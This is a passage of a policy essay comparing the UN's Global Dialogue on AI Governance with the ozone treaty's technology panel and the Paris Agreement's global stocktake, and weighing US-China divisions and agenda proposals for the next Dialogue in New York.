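The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, is the strongest case for assessment. In 1979, two studies examined how far the United States could cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One put the maximum at 25% at any price and the other at 50%. Both largely reflected what industry said, and nobody outside industry knew enough to contradict it. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* explains how this changed after 1987, when governments agreed to cut CFC use by half.

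Companies that used CFCs, for instance as refrigerants or solvents, now urgently needed replacements. UNEP's *Assessment Panel Overview* dates the treaty's expert panels to 1988. The technology panel recruited mainly from these companies and at first excluded the chemicals' producers, whom negotiators distrusted. Its members had overlapping knowledge but different commercial interests, so they could catch each other's exaggerations. The panel often reported that deeper and faster cuts were possible, and it was usually right. Within 15 years, ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by 95%.

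Governments tightened specific limits after the technology panel told them what was feasible, so the panel's influence is visible here. A conference talk, *The Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion and Its Impacts on Environmental Policy*, gives similar credit to the separate assessments of ozone science made every four years. But the first binding cuts came before the technology panel, so the panel helped governments strengthen a rule they had already made.

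The IPCC's work on ways to reduce emissions was much less successful than that of the ozone groups, according to an early 2000s article in Issues in Science and Technology. Few industry experts took part, and the teams covered broad themes, whereas the ozone groups had studied one use of one chemical at a time.

#### The global stocktake

The Paris Agreement's global stocktake is the closest parallel to Rebecca Finlay's proposal that each Dialogue measure the field against a baseline. Every five years, countries review their collective progress on climate change, and each must then explain how the result informed its next national plan. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covers 64 of the plans that followed, and C2ES's *NDCs 3.0* (2025) covers those submitted by late August 2025.

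| What the new plans contained | Share of plans | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the stocktake informed the plan | 88% | UNFCCC |
| Information to support that statement | 80% | UNFCCC |
| A policy or number for at least one of the stocktake's goals on emissions | 83% | C2ES |
| Any reference to phasing down coal power without carbon capture | 41% | C2ES |
| Any reference to phasing out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies | 24% | C2ES |
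| A policy or number for ending deforestation by 2030 | 3% | C2ES |

Almost every country could say that the stocktake had informed its plan, partly because the rules required countries to address this. Far fewer took up its specific demands. Even when a plan matches the stocktake, the stocktake may not have influenced it, since a country can build solar farms for its own reasons. Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2026) therefore examined whether 75 plans cited the stocktake as a guide or merely covered the same themes.

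The stocktake's effect on emissions is uncertain, and the estimate depends on the comparison used. IISD (2025) reports that, with 86 plans submitted, projected global emissions in 2035 were about 12% below 2019 levels, and that without these commitments they would have risen by 20% to 48%. But Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* found that the new targets for 2035 made no difference to projected warming. Climate Action Tracker's comparison is the better test of the stocktake, because countries had made many commitments before it began. UNFCCC adds that the new plans roughly follow a straight line from countries' existing targets for 2030 to their existing long-term ones. Many governments might therefore have written much the same plan without the stocktake.

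Indirect effects are possible. IDDRI, a French research institute, cites assessments that the stocktake sent important signals, spread knowledge about low-emission transitions and influenced how investors think about energy.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A treaty backed the ozone panel, and companies joined because they needed help to comply with it. No international rule puts AI developers under the same pressure. They also compete fiercely, and the ozone panel's method works badly when members expect its judgement to decide whether their own product succeeds. AI's users mostly want better models, whereas the users of CFCs wanted to stop using them.

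Part of the method might still transfer. A panel could be drawn from banks, hospitals and software firms that depend on AI models without making them. These firms have good reason to want reliable tests. They would know a lot about how models fail in use and would have less interest than developers in playing those failures down.

AI researchers often depend on developers for access to the systems they study, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without industry permission. AI assessments are also harder to compare over time, because benchmarks may be useless after one year. Temperature and carbon dioxide have agreed units, so climate assessments made ten years apart are comparable.

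Experts also agree less about AI than about the causes of climate change. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes Pouget and Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate and biodiversity. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, where governments may most need advice. Still, governments may not need full agreement among experts before acting. In the ozone case, they agreed to cuts while estimates of what the cuts would cost still varied widely.

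Rules for AI should in one way be easier to enforce than rules for greenhouse gases, because only a dozen or so companies build the most capable models, while billions of people and firms emit greenhouse gases. If governments agreed on a rule for those models, they would have few companies to inspect. Freely downloadable models weaken this advantage, since anyone can alter them after release.

### Verdicts on the UN process

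The UN's supporters see bringing nearly every country together as an achievement in itself. Aneja and Gupta see the choice of co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia as an effort to move attention away from the usual Western states. Several participants in the Brookings discussion thought Geneva was the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. If Clark and colleagues are right that governments tend to ignore assessments they regard as somebody else's, broad participation matters for the assessments' influence as well as for fairness.

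But an assembly of every country may agree on very little. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) accepts that universal membership, the source of the Dialogue's legitimacy, is also its greatest difficulty. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, reports, for example, that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The scholars think access to AI technology is the one recurring theme that could produce commitments.

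They may be right, but access is a different subject from safety. In the written submissions, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A forum that delivers capacity-building could meet its own goals and still leave the gaps in AI safety largely unchanged. The one area where the two aims overlap is helping more countries test models themselves.

Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora complain instead that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them work separately, with no structured way to talk to one another. This is slightly unfair, since the Panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, but a presentation is a poor substitute for the long exchange that Clark and colleagues found important.

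There are several ways to bring the tracks together. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests letting governments vote on the wording of the Panel's annual report and add footnotes that record dissent. The footnotes would threaten scientific credibility less than the votes, because readers would see both the finding and the objection. More simply, diplomats could send the Panel written questions before it drafts its next report.

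#### The United States and China

The most serious practical limit is that the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, want different things from the UN. The United States hosts about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN Panel figures cited by Brookings. A baseline that American developers ignored would leave out much of the most advanced AI.

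Despite its opposition, the United States still took part in some international discussions. After voting against the Panel's members in February, it sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva, where she emphasised adoption and economic growth. At the Security Council, its representative warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also built its own coalition, and in June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington that favours a pro-growth approach to AI.

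China publicly supports the UN but is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, few of them African and none Western. Speakers in the Brookings discussion thought the project was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China was doing more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models.

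Some participants feared that rival American and Chinese groupings would split governance in two, but membership is less divided than that suggests. Costa Rica and El Salvador, which provided a co-lead and a co-chair in Geneva, both joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains, ten days before the Dialogue opened. Small countries apparently see no contradiction in working through both the UN and an American initiative. This supports one speaker's idea that the UN could coordinate the work of existing bodies, like the conductor of an orchestra. Those bodies would still have to accept the UN's coordination, and participants agreed that any multilateral forum would do better with the United States engaged.

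#### Whether talk replaces rules

A last worry is that an annual Dialogue lets governments appear to act while they delay regulation. The five civil society coalitions whose report the Global Network Initiative published want the Dialogue to lay the groundwork for binding accountability standards. They also want bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, such as biometric mass surveillance. The outcomes of the Geneva meeting don't oblige anyone to lay that groundwork or restrict those uses.

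Defenders of the Dialogue can argue that it was never meant to produce rules so soon. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 meeting of diplomats expected it first to build trust and shared understanding. They also tied its credibility to concrete outcomes, "even if incremental". That is a fair standard, and the Dialogue has achieved little by that standard so far.

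There is no good evidence that international discussion has displaced regulation. The EU postponed its obligations for high-risk AI in the same summer, but it had been moving toward a delay before the Geneva meeting. The objection would be stronger if governments began to cite the Dialogue as a reason not to legislate at home.

### Plans for New York

The second Dialogue has a harder task than the first, because its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings". On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed as co-chairs Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the meeting will be back to back with a UN forum on science and technology for development, so some delegations may not have to travel twice.

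The new co-chairs start from limited agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that even the Summary from Geneva records differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The co-chairs also have little time, because the Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more meeting.

There are already competing proposals for the agenda. Besides a baseline and a formal channel for the Panel's evidence, Finlay and Bogantes want a trust fund for participants, like the one that supports the IPCC. Research on the IPCC also supports helping countries participate. Center for Global Development's *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, written for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections, draws two main lessons for a new body, which are to help poorer countries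 take part and to design the body from the start so that people act on its findings. Finlay and Bogantes also suggest that a few countries run joint trials of new AI systems under their regulators' supervision, as financial regulators already do with new products. The civil society coalitions want a working group on authentic content, with specific results due by the New York meeting.

Child protection may be the easiest subject to agree on. It recurs in the Summary, and the G7 made commitments on it in June. Yet a common understanding that children deserve protection would change little, because hardly anyone disagrees. An agreement to use the same form for reporting AI incidents that harm children would be a smaller promise, but reviewers could check in September 2027 how many countries had adopted it.
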